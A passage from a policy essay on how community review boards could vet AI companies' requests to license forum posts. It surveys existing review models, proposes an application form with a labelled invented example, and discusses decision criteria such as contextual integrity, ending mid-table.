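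The weakness was that the group's five members never had to see a project if a research lead considered it harmless. All five were employees, and Facebook would not identify them, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in ETCentric's *Facebook Reveals More on Ethical Regulation of its Research*. Jackman gave no figures for projects that the group had refused or changed, so outsiders could not tell whether anyone had ever used the veto. Facebook had also written the procedure itself and said it was designed to be flexible, which is sensible in a new process but also meant that the company could loosen it.

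Jackman describes a process for reviewing research by Facebook's own staff. A similar group at Reddit would have reviewed experiments on users, but possibly not a contract to supply users' posts to Google.

### A board that could excuse companies from asking

In February 2015 the White House published a draft privacy law that would have given company review boards a legal role. Under the Obama administration's *Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights Act of 2015* (2015), a company that used personal data in a way that was not "reasonable in light of context" would have had to examine the privacy risks, warn people in time to act, and give them some way of limiting their exposure. It could skip the warning and the choice if it was analysing data under the supervision of a Privacy Review Board that the FTC had approved. The board first had to find that:

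- it was impractical to give people the warning and the choice;
- the analysis would probably bring substantial benefits, and not only to the company;
- the company had taken reasonable steps to reduce the privacy risks;
- the likely benefits outweighed the likely privacy risks.

The draft did not specify who would sit on a board and left the minimum requirements to the FTC. The FTC would have had to weigh independence against cost and openness against confidentiality, and to consider whether boards inside a company needed different rules from outside ones. It could also have withdrawn its approval of a board.

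After a refusal, the company could still have continued the project under the ordinary rule, which required it to warn people and offer them a choice. This arrangement is clever because a refusal burdens the company but lets the people in the data decide for themselves. A platform could adopt a version of it. If its community review board refused a request, the AI company could still have posts from members who individually agreed.

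The draft would have done little for Reddit's members, however. Its definition of personal data excluded anything "generally available to the public through lawful means". This exclusion resembles the Common Rule's exemption for public information and covers most of what AI companies want. The benefit test was also fairly easy to pass. Somebody other than the company had to benefit, but not necessarily anybody whose data it was using, so the users of a new chatbot would have counted.

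The draft law would have required a company passing personal data to someone else to bind the recipient to the promises it had made about those data. That clause would still be useful today, because Reddit's members have only Huffman's word that its licensees face such limits. The draft law attracted little support, as Ad Law Access reported within weeks in *Obama Administration Receives Little Support for the Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights* (2015). Congress never passed it, so the boards have no record to assess.

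### Review tied to grants, and a model from biology

Stanford University has tried out a board, the Ethics and Society Review, that looks at harm an IRB leaves aside. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, write that they created it because AI research can harm people who were never subjects of a study. The reviewers are academic colleagues who know about technology and ethics. They read grant proposals submitted to a major AI institute and help applicants describe what their work might do to society and how to reduce the harm (Satz, Bernstein and Levi, 2021, *STANU Developing An Ethics Review Board for Artificial Intelligence Research*).

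The institute withholds the grant until the researchers complete the review. This gives them a strong reason to answer criticism, much as federal money does for an IRB. However, the panel's job is to improve projects, and it does not approve or reject them as an IRB does. In surveys and interviews, 58 per cent of the researchers felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all the researchers were willing to submit future projects to it. They also wanted more help thinking through the issues.

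These answers are encouraging, since academics might easily have treated the review as one more form to fill in. But the researchers may have been polite, because colleagues ran the review and their funding depended on it. Their answers also can't show whether the changes prevented any harm. The review widened the list of harms considered but gave the people whom the AI might affect no part in judging them.

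*Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (Jordan, 2019), published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank, uses the biosafety committees at institutions that do genetic engineering as a model. These committees have at least five members, two of them from outside. The amount of review depends on the danger. For some experiments with rodents, scientists only have to notify the committee when they start. For an experiment that might make a disease resistant to an important drug, they need approval from both the committee and the director of the National Institutes of Health.

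Jordan proposed four similar risk groups for AI, the first for harmless programs such as one that adjusts a game to its player. Local committees would refer the most dangerous projects to a federal committee, which Congress would have to authorise. She wanted AI specialists to have real power on the committees, as vets do on those that review animal research, and thought that AI systems might eventually deserve representation too. She proposed no comparable role for people whose writing had gone into the systems.

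Her idea of a public register of projects would suit an online community better. Pharmaceutical companies already list their clinical trials on public registers while protecting commercial secrets, and Jordan argued that AI developers could do the same. A Reddit user could then at least look up which companies had asked for posts and why. Her risk groups would transfer less easily because they rank projects by how dangerous the finished system might be, and even a safe chatbot could drive away the people who answer questions on Stack Overflow.

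### What company boards looked like in practice

Most companies say little about their internal review of AI, so *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) relies on interviews with 17 people who worked with AI or data science, eight in industry and three each in universities, government and nonprofits. The interviews describe an earlier period. They ran from July to September 2023, and only three of the 17 people mentioned using generative AI at work.

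Eight interviewees said their organisation had a board or committee that reviewed algorithms. Such boards are probably less common among organisations in general, because the researchers recruited partly at an academic conference on fairness in AI and only about half of the people they contacted gave an interview. The researchers also chose to interview technical staff, who may know more about the paperwork than about what executives do with it.

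The boards' members included privacy officers, statisticians, lawyers, doctors and risk managers. The government board also had representatives of industry and nonprofits, but no patient, customer or ordinary member of the public appears in any of the eight descriptions. Five boards, both of those in finance and three of the four in health, could decide whether a project went ahead, by anything from a majority vote to unanimity. The government board and the only board at a technology company could not. The technology company's board reviewed documentation.

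Banks and hospitals already have regulators and staff whose job is to say no, which may explain the difference. Ten interviewees named fitting AI review into existing procedures as a condition of success, more than named any other condition. Seventeen interviews cannot establish the cause, and one technology company can't represent the whole industry. Still, a platform is more like that company than like a bank, and a board there would not necessarily gain real authority just by existing.

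Speed was less of a problem than Calo had feared. One interviewee in finance said that low-risk approvals could be nearly instant and complicated ones took between two weeks and a month. In health, a system that used patients' electronic records might need more than a year. Interviewees worried more about money. Thirteen of the 17 described tension between responsible AI and profit, and some expected review staff to be vulnerable in a downturn. Four thought that a company could use such work as marketing without doing much.

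Hardly any of the interviewees could say what a successful board would achieve. Organisations measured success by counting reviews, approvals or problems caught before release, and one interviewee suggested a good reputation and not being sued. The federal overseers of IRBs still have the same difficulty after half a century. None of the interviewees thought an IRB was sufficient for AI.

### When the community controls the research

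Outside companies, the strongest demands for control have come from people who agreed to one study and later learned they had been included in another. In 1990 researchers from Arizona State University began taking blood from members of the Havasupai, a small tribe in the Grand Canyon, who wanted to know why so many of them had diabetes. Scientists later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration into the Americas. The consent form referred broadly to behavioural and medical disorders, so the researchers could say they had permission for at least some of these studies.

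The tribe sued in 2004. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 and return the remaining blood. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the later studies had been lawful.

An IRB looking for risks to individuals could easily have missed the harm to the tribe as a group. Removing every name would have protected the donors' privacy, but a paper about inbreeding in the tribe could stigmatise all its members, including those who had given no blood. The migration research also contradicted the tribe's account of its own origins. The case resembles the reuse of online posts in one respect, because people supplied material for a purpose they understood and others found new uses for it. But the Havasupai could get their blood back, whereas a forum cannot retrieve its posts from a trained model.

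The Navajo Nation set up its Human Research Review Board in 1996, before the Havasupai lawsuit. The tribal government appoints the members. Navajo law requires researchers to get the board's approval before studying people within the Nation and to return to the board before they publish. The Nation claims ownership of the data, and in 2002 it imposed a moratorium on genetic research.

These rules address things that an ordinary IRB leaves to the researcher. The board can ask what the Navajo people will gain from a study, whether the findings might harm them as a group, and what will happen to the data when the study ends. A scientist who wants to use old data for a new idea must ask the board again. The Common Rule does not override tribal laws that give extra protection.

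Control over publication is harder to defend for an online forum than for a tribe. Tribal members can vote out a government that suppresses a study they needed to see, but moderators do not usually face elections. If moderators could veto publication, they could block research showing that a subreddit gave dangerous medical advice or that they treated newcomers badly. A community review board would have a better case for controlling what a company did with the posts than what anyone wrote about the forum.

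### Advice, and a board of residents that can deny

Most communities that researchers study have no government of their own. The usual substitute is a community advisory board, whose members share something relevant with the research participants, such as a neighbourhood, an ethnicity or a history of the same disease. Schmanda, Giles and colleagues describe its role as advisory, with members raising concerns that researchers might miss and suggesting acceptable ways of working. The Bronx Community Research Review Board in New York is also advisory. Residents discuss planned health studies with the researchers and give their opinions, but an IRB can approve a study that the residents dislike.

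An advisory board can still change a lot. A researcher who learns early that a question is insulting will normally rewrite it. Advice works less well when the two sides want incompatible things. If a forum did not want its threads used for training, its advisers could not resolve the objection by improving the wording of a licence.

Residents, researchers and community leaders founded the Great Lakes Community Review Board, a recent organisation based in Indianapolis, because they thought that IRBs gave communities no advocate and let researchers take local knowledge without giving anything back. Anyone committed to community-led research can join after completing two courses, one on human-subjects research and one on the ethics of working with communities. The full board reviews applications from public health, social science, law and other fields, but not clinical trials. It can approve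 a study, approve it with conditions, ask for a substantially new version or deny it. It tells applicants to allow six to eight weeks.

Applicants must show how the research will benefit the community and how its members will take part at every stage. The board strongly encourages payment but does not require it, and also accepts training or shared ownership of the results. This test is much stricter than the one in the 2015 draft law because the benefit has to reach the residents. Stack Overflow could not have met it by pointing out that programmers everywhere would benefit from a better coding assistant.

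But how much a denial from the board matters depends on who is applying. University researchers get the board's review in addition to their IRB's, so a researcher it denies could generally carry on with the IRB's approval. Someone without an institution, who needs a recognised review for a grant or a journal, has more to lose. The board is trying to strengthen its position by asking funders to require community review for projects they fund. If a large foundation agreed, a university researcher who was denied could lose the grant.

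The board also can't require researchers to publish, though it encourages them to and promises public access to applications and to updates on approved projects. It pays members from review fees, but applicants pay when they apply, so the board loses no money at the time by denying an application, though over the longer term it needs researchers to keep applying. In its description of itself, the board still promised a fee schedule and nonprofit registration "soon" and reported no decisions. It reviews research from any location, which raises the question of how well members around the Great Lakes can represent a neighbourhood in Texas.

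Online volunteers have inspired a separate design for ethical review. In citizen science projects, members of the public help to analyse data, often through websites and games, and some feel that they partly own the results. Vepřek, Seymour and Michelucci (2020) argued in *Human computation requires and enables a new approach to ethical review* that IRBs misunderstand these volunteers by treating them as subjects when they are often closer to colleagues. People who have spent years answering programming questions online might also object to being treated as subjects.

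They proposed that an ethics expert work alongside the researcher inside a test copy of the project, where both could see what a participant would see. If the existing guidelines gave no clear answer, the expert would call in volunteers from the community, and their conclusions could lead to changes in the guidelines. A searchable public archive would keep the reports, so that a later project could reuse an approved design and reviewers could concentrate on what was new.

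The archive would help a platform that received dozens of similar requests from AI companies, and a board that had tried out a chatbot would know more about it than one that had only read a description. But the volunteers would depend on the expert to call them, just as Facebook's five depended on research leads, so they would never see a hard question that the expert considered easy. The proposal also treats review as a collaboration towards approval. That suits scientists and volunteers who want the same project to succeed, but it gives a community that doesn't want to take part little chance to refuse.

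### Where the power to refuse came from

The Navajo Nation's board has the strongest power, because the government that created it by law can exclude researchers from its territory. The five company boards in Hadley and colleagues' interviews could stop projects, and Facebook's group could stop those that reached it, but their power came from their employers. That power was perhaps most secure in finance and health, where a company that ignored its own reviewers might later have to explain itself to a regulator. Stanford's review relied on control of a grant, and a denial from the Great Lakes board affects only people who need its approval. The boards in the 2015 draft law could have withheld a legal exemption. Calo left open what power a board would have, and the Bronx board can only persuade.

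None of these bodies has been in quite the same position as a subreddit, where members write the posts but Reddit stores them and signs the contracts. Moderators can hide a subreddit from the public, much as the Navajo Nation can keep researchers off its land, but they do it with a setting that Reddit can remove.

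## The application: what an AI company would have to disclose

A board with the power to refuse a deal still needs to know what the AI company wants. No existing form can be copied, so most parts of the one proposed here come from the committees that control access to American genetic data and from the EU procedure researchers use to request data from large platforms.

### When a company would have to apply

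An AI company should apply before a platform signs a new deal with it. It should apply again before a renewal, because by then it can report what it did with the posts. Google was in that position when its Reddit agreement came up for renewal in 2026.

A new use of data under an existing contract is easier to miss. Suppose a company has a licence to quote posts in search answers and later decides to train a model on them. If the contract is loosely worded, the company doesn't need a new one, and the platform and the board might not hear of the change. The original contract would have to require the company to apply again for a new use.

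A platform's own AI work, like Stack Overflow's, should also require review. Otherwise, the platform could avoid the board by training a model on its members' posts and selling access to the model instead of the posts. In these cases, the platform would fill in the form, and its staff on the board should not vote.

Some uses shouldn't need an application. There is little point in making a volunteer moderator fill in a form for a spam filter that sends posts to a language model all day, provided that nobody keeps the posts or trains a model on them.

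### Three levels of review

A board that gave every request a full hearing would soon have a backlog. Three levels would probably be enough:

- Quick review, for small requests that the company can undo. A company wants 5,000 public posts from a cooking forum to test whether its model can recognise spam, and will delete them after three months. One experienced member can approve this.
- Panel review, for larger requests that the platform can still cut off. A chatbot maker wants to look up public programming answers and show them with a link and the writer's name. A few users, moderators and staff check the terms.
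- Full review, for anything that is hard to reverse or could seriously hurt people. A company wants to train a model on years of posts from a health forum. The whole board decides.

A forum's subject is not a reliable guide to how sensitive its posts are. A cooking forum may well have a thread about feeding a parent who is dying of cancer. Sorting requests by subject, with health forums at the top and cooking at the bottom, would be simpler but could miss such threads. The American Medical Informatics Association warned the US National Institutes of Health against a similar shortcut in its *NIH RFI Draft NIH Controlled Access Data Policy and GDS Policy*, saying that the risk of identifying somebody depends increasingly on context and on what other data are available to combine.

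The applicant could suggest a level of review, but the board's office should choose it, and any board member should be able to move a request to a higher level. Otherwise the members might never see a risky request, which was the weakness of Facebook's review group.

### The genetic archive: two weeks

NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) holds genetic data alongside information about people's health. A data access committee of federal employees reviews requests for access.

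NCBI's *Starting Point to Applying for dbGaP Data*, a guide from the NIH centre that administers the archive, explains the application form. A senior researcher chooses datasets and describes the planned research in up to 2,000 characters, with another 1,100 for non-specialists. She names her collaborators and the person responsible for her institution's computer security. An official who can legally bind the institution must approve the request before the committee sees it.

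The committee then checks whether the research fits the limits in the original participants' consent forms. If people agreed only to cancer research, for example, a study of alcoholism would not fit. A 2017 entry in NCBI's *GaP FAQ Archive* (2009) gives two weeks as the average committee review time, but times vary a lot. A researcher complained in NIH's *dbGaP Public Comments Data Submission Access Management* that several committees took one to three working days while the cancer institute's took two months.

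About 1,123 lead researchers submit 4,430 requests a year, according to NIH (2026) in a filing to the White House budget office. NIH estimates that the form takes the researcher 45 minutes and the institution's official another 30. Running the system costs $7.5 million a year, or about $1,700 per request, though the money also pays for taking in new studies. The budget lists developers, contractors and computers, but not committee members' time.

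A platform would receive far fewer requests, but it couldn't expect to handle them as quickly. The NIH committees are fast partly because they have a narrow question to answer, most of which participants settled when they signed their consent forms. Forum members never set such limits. A community board could set some in advance, such as "no training on support forums", and then check most requests against them. Mozilla Data Collective, a data-sharing service that Mozilla launched in 2025, similarly lets whoever contributes a dataset choose its licence and conditions.

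NIH also divides the work among committees by subject, a useful way to avoid having one distant board judge hundreds of unfamiliar forums. According to NIH's *Data Access Request (DAR) Approvals and Disapprovals by Data Access Committee (DAC)*, a single committee handles addiction, ageing and mental health for four institutes. Reddit could similarly have one panel for health forums and another for programming.

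### The EU procedure: 80 working days and no approvals

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request non-public data from very large platforms to study "systemic risks", such as threats to elections. An AI company could not use this route to obtain training data, because applicants must be independent of commercial interests. But the procedure is a good test of how much information an application can require.

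The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Researchers must prove that they work for a research organisation, disclose their funding, describe the data they need and explain why. They must also identify the privacy and security risks and promise to publish their results free of charge. The regulator in the country where the platform is based, usually Ireland, has 80 working days to decide, and can extend this if it gives reasons.

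Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi applied for TikTok data as part of a three-person team on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The team wanted to study paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, and two of its members had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. *If at first you don't succeed* (Goanta and Iamnitchi, 2026) reports that the Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 on five of seven counts. The regulator found that the applicants had not proved they were researchers, because their documents were not in one of its official languages.

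Few others have got further. In a survey described in Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA two year on and what's next*, 103 researchers expected to submit 602 applications in the first year. Regulators had received 49 by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Stating a plan in a survey takes little effort, so some shortfall was likely. But none of the applications had succeeded by 16 September, according to Bruns's conference notes, *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026).

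The system is new, and the data can be extremely sensitive. Goanta and Iamnitchi themselves accept that strict safeguards are appropriate. Still, a community board that copied the EU form would mainly deter students and small nonprofits, since Google has lawyers who can complete it. The board's office could deter fewer of them by checking each application for missing documents in the first week and returning incomplete ones for correction. The NIH committees already ask for revisions when necessary.

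### The form, field by field

The company would first list the forums it wants, the kinds of record (posts, comments, votes, edit histories), the first and last dates and the approximate number of items. A request for "all public content" would not be specific enough. The company would also have to explain why it needs, for example, ten years of posts when two might do, much as EU applicants must justify the amount of data they request. A precise list lets the board work out which moderators to consult and exclude a forum or period without rejecting the whole application.

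Reddit may soon have to do some of the groundwork for these disclosures. The EU designated it a very large platform on 31 August 2026, and it must comply with the additional duties by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*. One of those duties is to publish a catalogue of the data that researchers can request. AI companies could use the same catalogue if it is detailed enough, but the existing ones are "highly superficial so far", according to Bruns's notes.

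The company would state separately whether it wants private messages, moderators' notes or posts that members have deleted, and a request for any of these would mean full review. The company would also state how soon after a member deletes a post it would remove the post from its own copy, so that the board knows what it can promise members who change their minds.

Companies have an incentive to describe their purpose vaguely, since "improving our AI products" covers almost anything they might do later. The form would therefore list four uses separately:

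- Pre-training is the long first stage in which a model learns language and facts from an enormous mixture of text.
- Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection, often to change how the model behaves.
- Evaluation means testing a model on posts, for instance to see whether it gives the answer that programmers voted best.
- Live retrieval means looking up posts while a finished chatbot is answering somebody.

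The company would have to describe the product and who would use it, because the same fine-tuning method could produce a spelling checker or a bot that passes for a forum member. The board could then approve some uses and refuse others. The company would have to apply again for any later use outside this description.

Retention covers both the posts and the model trained on them. NIH sets a strict rule for models in *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025). It treats a generative model trained on controlled data, including the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), as derived from the data and covered by the same agreement. Researchers may share the model only with other approved users and may not keep it when the project closes. NIH is worried that a model could reveal its training data. It presented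 the rule as a stopgap and, two months later, issued a *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) that asked for ideas on preventing such leaks.

Researchers get access to dbGaP for a year, after which they must renew it or confirm that they have deleted the data. No company would agree to delete its main model whenever a forum's permission expired, but it might agree to delete a small fine-tuned model that it could rebuild without the posts. The board can therefore tell from the company's answer on retention whether it can grant permission for a limited time or only permanently.

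Under onward sharing, the company would name everyone else who might receive the posts or the model, including cloud suppliers, contractors and customers. It would also explain what would happen if another company bought it. The dbGaP agreement prohibits passing data to anyone not named in the request, and NIH considers pasting such data into a public chatbot a breach. An AI company should have to disclose whether it plans to publish the model for anyone to download, because nobody could recall the copies. The board needs this information to decide whom its conditions must cover.

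Removing usernames does little to prevent identification if anyone can paste a sentence into a search engine and find the original post. The company would explain what else it would remove, whether it would combine the posts with other data, and how it would test whether the model repeats them word for word. If the board found the protections too weak, it could ask for more or change the form of access. EU regulators can require researchers to analyse data inside a secure computer system without receiving a copy. This arrangement could work for evaluation, but it would be awkward for pre-training, where the company mixes the posts with text from thousands of other sources.

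The company would disclose what it is paying, to whom, and whether the amount depends on approval. EU applicants must give similar details of their funding. The company's disclosure would let board members see how much the platform stands to gain before they decide how much weight to give its staff's advice and whether to ask for something for the forum.

The last field is a draft of the public summary. NIH publishes the names and institutions of people who request dbGaP data, and calls this "an important ethical underpinning" of its policy. When an EU regulator sends a platform a request on a researcher's behalf, the regulator publishes the topic, the data and the terms of access. A community board should publish its summary before deciding, so that members' objections can affect the decision. Checking whether the company's answers were true would come after approval.

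A senior employee should sign the AI company's application. Under NIH's *How to Request and Access Datasets from dbGaP*, graduate students and postdoctoral researchers cannot apply because the applicant must be able to answer for the whole team. The AI company's signatory should similarly have authority over both the product and the data, so a junior employee in the partnerships department would not qualify.

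### What the law already makes companies disclose

Two laws require AI developers to disclose something about their training data. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they trained on, using a template from the European Commission. This requirement took effect in August 2025 for new models, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a general description of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain personal information.

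The Commission has been able to enforce the EU duty with fines since 2 August 2026. It can fine a model provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after the fines took effect, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Anyone can report a suspected breach through a new complaints channel, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, so a moderator could complain about a missing summary.

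But members of a single forum would learn little from the disclosures either law requires. The EU template requires companies to list the web domains from which they scraped the most content. A company that scraped Reddit heavily would probably have to name reddit.com, but not the subreddits. If it bought the posts instead, it might only have to state that it had commercial licences and what type of content they covered. The description California requires is similarly general.

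A bigger problem is that companies publish the EU summary when they release the model, after training is finished. The summary also covers only training, so a company whose chatbot looks up a forum's posts without training on them may not have to disclose this. Neither law gives the forum a chance to refuse. Both are more useful as a check, since a board could compare a company's public summary with its application.

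### Trade secrets

AI companies would reasonably object that a completed form reveals too much. A competitor could learn which forums make a model better at medicine, or how much the company was willing to pay for them. The company might also have to announce a product months before it was ready.

The usual reply to concerns about commercial secrecy is to review the application in confidence and publish a summary. The EU regulation takes a similar approach to researchers' access to platform data. Regulators must consider a platform's trade secrets when they set the terms of access, and commercial concerns may justify additional confidentiality but do not automatically justify refusal. Members of a community board would sign confidentiality agreements and read the whole application, and the company would have to give a reason for each item it wanted to keep private.

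Some items should always be public: the company's name, the forums, the dates, the uses, who else gets the data, and when permission ends. Members need this information to decide whether they object. The price could stay private for a year or two, and security details and training methods for longer.

This arrangement would put moderators on the board in an uncomfortable position, because they might know that a deal was worth millions while their own forum was arguing about whether it was worth anything. Secrecy claims also deserve some scepticism. According to Bruns's notes on a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller, platforms argued when the EU was writing its rules that their data were too sensitive to trust to researchers, although they regularly sold the same data to paying customers.

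### An invented application

The company, the forum and all the figures below are invented. Quillmere makes chatbots for healthcare businesses. Lantern is a support forum for people with chronic pain. It has 400,000 members and runs on a large discussion platform.

| Field | Quillmere's answer |
|---|---|
| Reason for applying | New deal. Quillmere has never used Lantern's posts. The chief product officer signs the form. |
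| Data and dates | All public posts and comments from 1 January 2016 to 31 December 2025, about 6 million items from 150,000 accounts. For live retrieval, new public posts as members write them. |
| Deleted and private material | No private messages, moderators' notes or posts already deleted. Quillmere will remove later deletions from its stored copy within 30 days, but cannot remove them from a trained model. |
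| Purpose | Fine-tuning a chatbot that answers questions about living with pain; evaluation on 20,000 posts kept out of training; live retrieval of new posts. No pre-training. |
| Retention | Two years for the posts. Quillmere wants to keep the trained model indefinitely. |
| Onward sharing | One cloud supplier will store the posts. A chain of pain clinics and a health insurer will use the chatbot but will not receive the posts or a copy of the model. A buyer of Quillmere would acquire everything. |
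| Protection against identification | Quillmere will remove usernames, place names and exact dates before training. It will test whether the chatbot repeats posts word for word. Live answers will quote posts without usernames, though a web search could still find the originals. |
| Payment | $600,000 to the platform over two years if the board approves. Nothing to Lantern or its moderators. |
| What the public will be told | "Quillmere wants to use ten years of Lantern's public posts to train and test a chatbot for people with chronic pain. The chatbot will also quote new posts. Clinics and a health insurer will pay for it. We cannot remove your posts from the chatbot's training once it is finished." Quillmere asks to keep the price and the customers' names confidential. |

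The request would go to full review because it involves health and a model that Quillmere wants to keep. The form doesn't cover whether the insurer can read its customers' questions to the chatbot, and the board would probably want to know that before ruling. The fee comes to ten cents per post, or $1.50 per member, and all of it goes to the platform.

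## The decision: criteria, conditions and individual choice

Quillmere's application describes what the company wants to do with Lantern's posts, but the board still needs a way to judge it. Neither the fact that the posts are public nor the fact that nobody agreed to this use is much help. The first would justify approving almost everything, and the second would justify refusing almost everything, since hardly anyone who wrote about back pain in 2016 was thinking about chatbots.

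### Does the new use fit the old setting?

The privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum offered a better test in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004). Under contextual integrity, a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of the setting it came from. In an example from Bit by Bit's *Privacy*, many patients are happy for one doctor to pass their records to another, but would object if a marketing firm could buy them. Labeling the records "private" or "public" would not distinguish these two cases.

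A flow has five features, and a change in any of them can change what people expect, as *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) explains in applying the idea to AI. They are the person the information is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes (the "transmission principle"). A reviewer of the Lantern request could turn them into questions:

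- Who are the posts about? Members write about themselves, but also about husbands, bosses and doctors who never joined.
- Who is passing them on? Members shared the posts with one another, and now the platform is selling them.
- Who receives them? Until now it was other people in pain and anyone else who came to read. Quillmere's customers include a health insurer.
- What do they contain? A thread about mattresses may include a post about running out of opioids.
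- On what terms did people share them? Members gave advice free, hoped for some in return, and could delete a post they regretted. Quillmere would pay the platform and could not remove a post from a trained model.

The course slides *Contextual integrity* give the rest of the procedure. The reviewer looks for an existing norm and checks whether the new flow complies with it. If that norm is missing, unclear or disputed, the reviewer weighs the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political principles, and the purposes of the setting. A forum's rules from 2016 are unlikely to mention AI training, so a board would nearly always have to weigh these considerations.

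The forum's purpose is probably the best place for a board to start, because members know what they come for. Starting there also avoids a weakness in any test based on expectations. Lenhart and Shilton (2025), in *I Feel Like All of This Is Already Happening Anyways?*, interviewed young adults about researchers' access to TikTok data and asked how well contextual integrity works when people may not know about the reuse. Members who have never heard of data licensing have no expectations about it, while those who assume that companies already take everything expect the worst, which a board shouldn't treat as permission.

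### Fair shares, and a permission that can lapse

A use can fit a forum's norms and still be a bad deal for its members. The Belmont Report's justice principle addresses this problem better than contextual integrity does. Its principle of respect for persons supports a right to stay out, and beneficence supports a limit on harm. However, *Beyond the Individual* (Zent, Yong et al., 2025) points out that the Belmont principles were not designed to address effects on an online community.

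A social licence is a community's continuing acceptance of how others reuse its data. The GovLab's *Reimagining Data Governance for AI*, written with the French development agency AFD, recommends it as a replacement for "static, binary, one-time consent". IDSD's *A Facilitator's Guide to Establishing a Social License for Data Reuse* describes three phases: finding out what people want, writing it down as clear terms, and enforcing and revisiting those terms.

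The GovLab and AFD intended their three phases for low- and middle-income countries, but the same order would suit a forum. A board that waited for applications would skip the first phase and ask Lantern's members what they wanted only after a $600,000 offer had arrived. The phases don't cover what a board should do when members disagree, so it would still need criteria and a vote.

A workable standard could combine all three approaches. Before approving a request, the board would have to find that:

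- the new use supports the forum's purpose, or at least does not undermine it;
- the conditions deal with any serious harm to individuals or to the community as a whole;
- the people who wrote the posts get something worthwhile in return;
- members who object can keep their own posts out;
- the permission has an end date, after which the company must ask again.

If the request failed one of these tests, the board would refuse it unless a contract term could fix the problem, in which case it would approve the request with that term. A chatbot meant to replace Lantern would fail the first test no matter how much Quillmere paid.

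### What users want

*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports a survey of 212 members of the public and 76 people who research or build AI. Ninety per cent of the public opposed training on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, and 4 per cent were in favour. Among the practitioners, 64 per cent were opposed and 31 per cent in favour. The researchers recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the exact figures may not hold for the general population. But the groups differed enough to make one wary of letting a platform's engineers guess what its users want.

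Opposition looks just as strong in noyb's *only 7% of users want Meta to use their personal data* (2025), a survey of 1,000 Meta users in Germany that the privacy group commissioned from the Gallup Institute. Only 7 per cent wanted Meta to train AI on their data. noyb was considering a class action against Meta, so it had a motive to find opposition. The survey's figures on notices are perhaps more useful to a board. Only 40 per cent of Instagram users remembered seeing Meta's notification in the app, and 39 per cent of Facebook users remembered the email.

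People can be more willing to share their data when someone asks and offers to pay. *Data marketplaces can increase the willingness to share social media data* (Alizadeh and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 American participants who used X. In the experiment with university researchers as buyers, 67 per cent were willing to sell their X archive, compared with 62 per cent in the experiment that also included small and medium-sized companies. Almost two thirds of those offered a marketplace named a price within the suggested range, which was never above $2.

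Quillmere's $600,000 comes to $4 for each of the 150,000 accounts whose posts it wants, so it could in principle pay the writers more than most of these X users asked. The comparison is rough because the participants were already doing online surveys for money, none of them had to hand anything over in the end, and an X archive is probably easier to part with than ten years of posts about chronic pain.

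These results are largely compatible with the surveys, because people can object to a company taking their posts without asking and still accept a decent offer. Among those who refused to sell, the most common concerns were who would use the data (60 and 66 per cent in the two experiments) and what the study was for (58 and 64 per cent). A board could answer both questions from the application form.

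### What four communities said about research

Zent and colleagues ran nine two-hour online workshops in which 64 people discussed how research affects their community as a whole, whereas surveys treat users as separate individuals. The participants came from Wikipedia; InTheRooms, where people recovering from addiction hold video meetings; CaringBridge, where patients and carers post health updates, usually for friends and family; and r/AskHistorians. Ordinary members of each community first met by themselves, and a later workshop also included organisers and researchers.

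Participants judged a study largely by whether it helped or hindered their community's "primary purpose", a phrase from Alcoholics Anonymous. They cared about methods as well as results. All four communities opposed deception, even though ethics boards often allow it in low-risk studies. In the InTheRooms workshop, whether participants would allow a bot in a recovery meeting depended on what it recorded. On CaringBridge, people worried that scraping would make members less open about their health, and one wanted to know whether the research followed the site's mission.

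The researchers turned these discussions into a framework called FACTORS, which has four functions: teaching researchers a community's norms, overseeing its "bright lines" (clear rules that nobody may break), giving the community something of value in return, and protecting scarce resources such as volunteers' time.

Clear, fixed rules would save a community review board a lot of work. Wikipedia once tried having a committee screen research proposals, but the committee could not keep up with their number and variety. Parts of its work survive as written guidelines, which participants considered more efficient. If Lantern published a rule such as "no AI that poses as a member", some companies would never apply, and others would change their product before applying.

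The workshops are weaker evidence about AI companies than about academics. Zent and colleagues write that their framework suits well-intentioned research in line with a community's values, and is less suited to cases of fundamental conflict. They also worked only with communities willing to talk. The team, from the University of Minnesota, had hoped to include Linux, but a partner advised against it because the university had already harmed that community.

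A test of purpose can also protect a community from criticism it needs. InTheRooms participants discussed how to stay positive if a study showed that the site did not help people stay in recovery. A board should therefore ask whether using the posts would damage the forum, not whether the results might embarrass it.

### What three disability organisations allowed and banned

Choksi, Huda and colleagues (2026), in *Terms of Care*, went further and had communities write actual terms. They worked with three disability organisations, each of which had put together 400 photos showing how its members wanted AI systems to depict them. After an interview and a webinar on licensing, one project lead from each organisation (called P1, P2 and P3 in the paper) spent an hour building a licence from a worksheet.

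| Organisation | Allowed | Banned |
|---|---|---|
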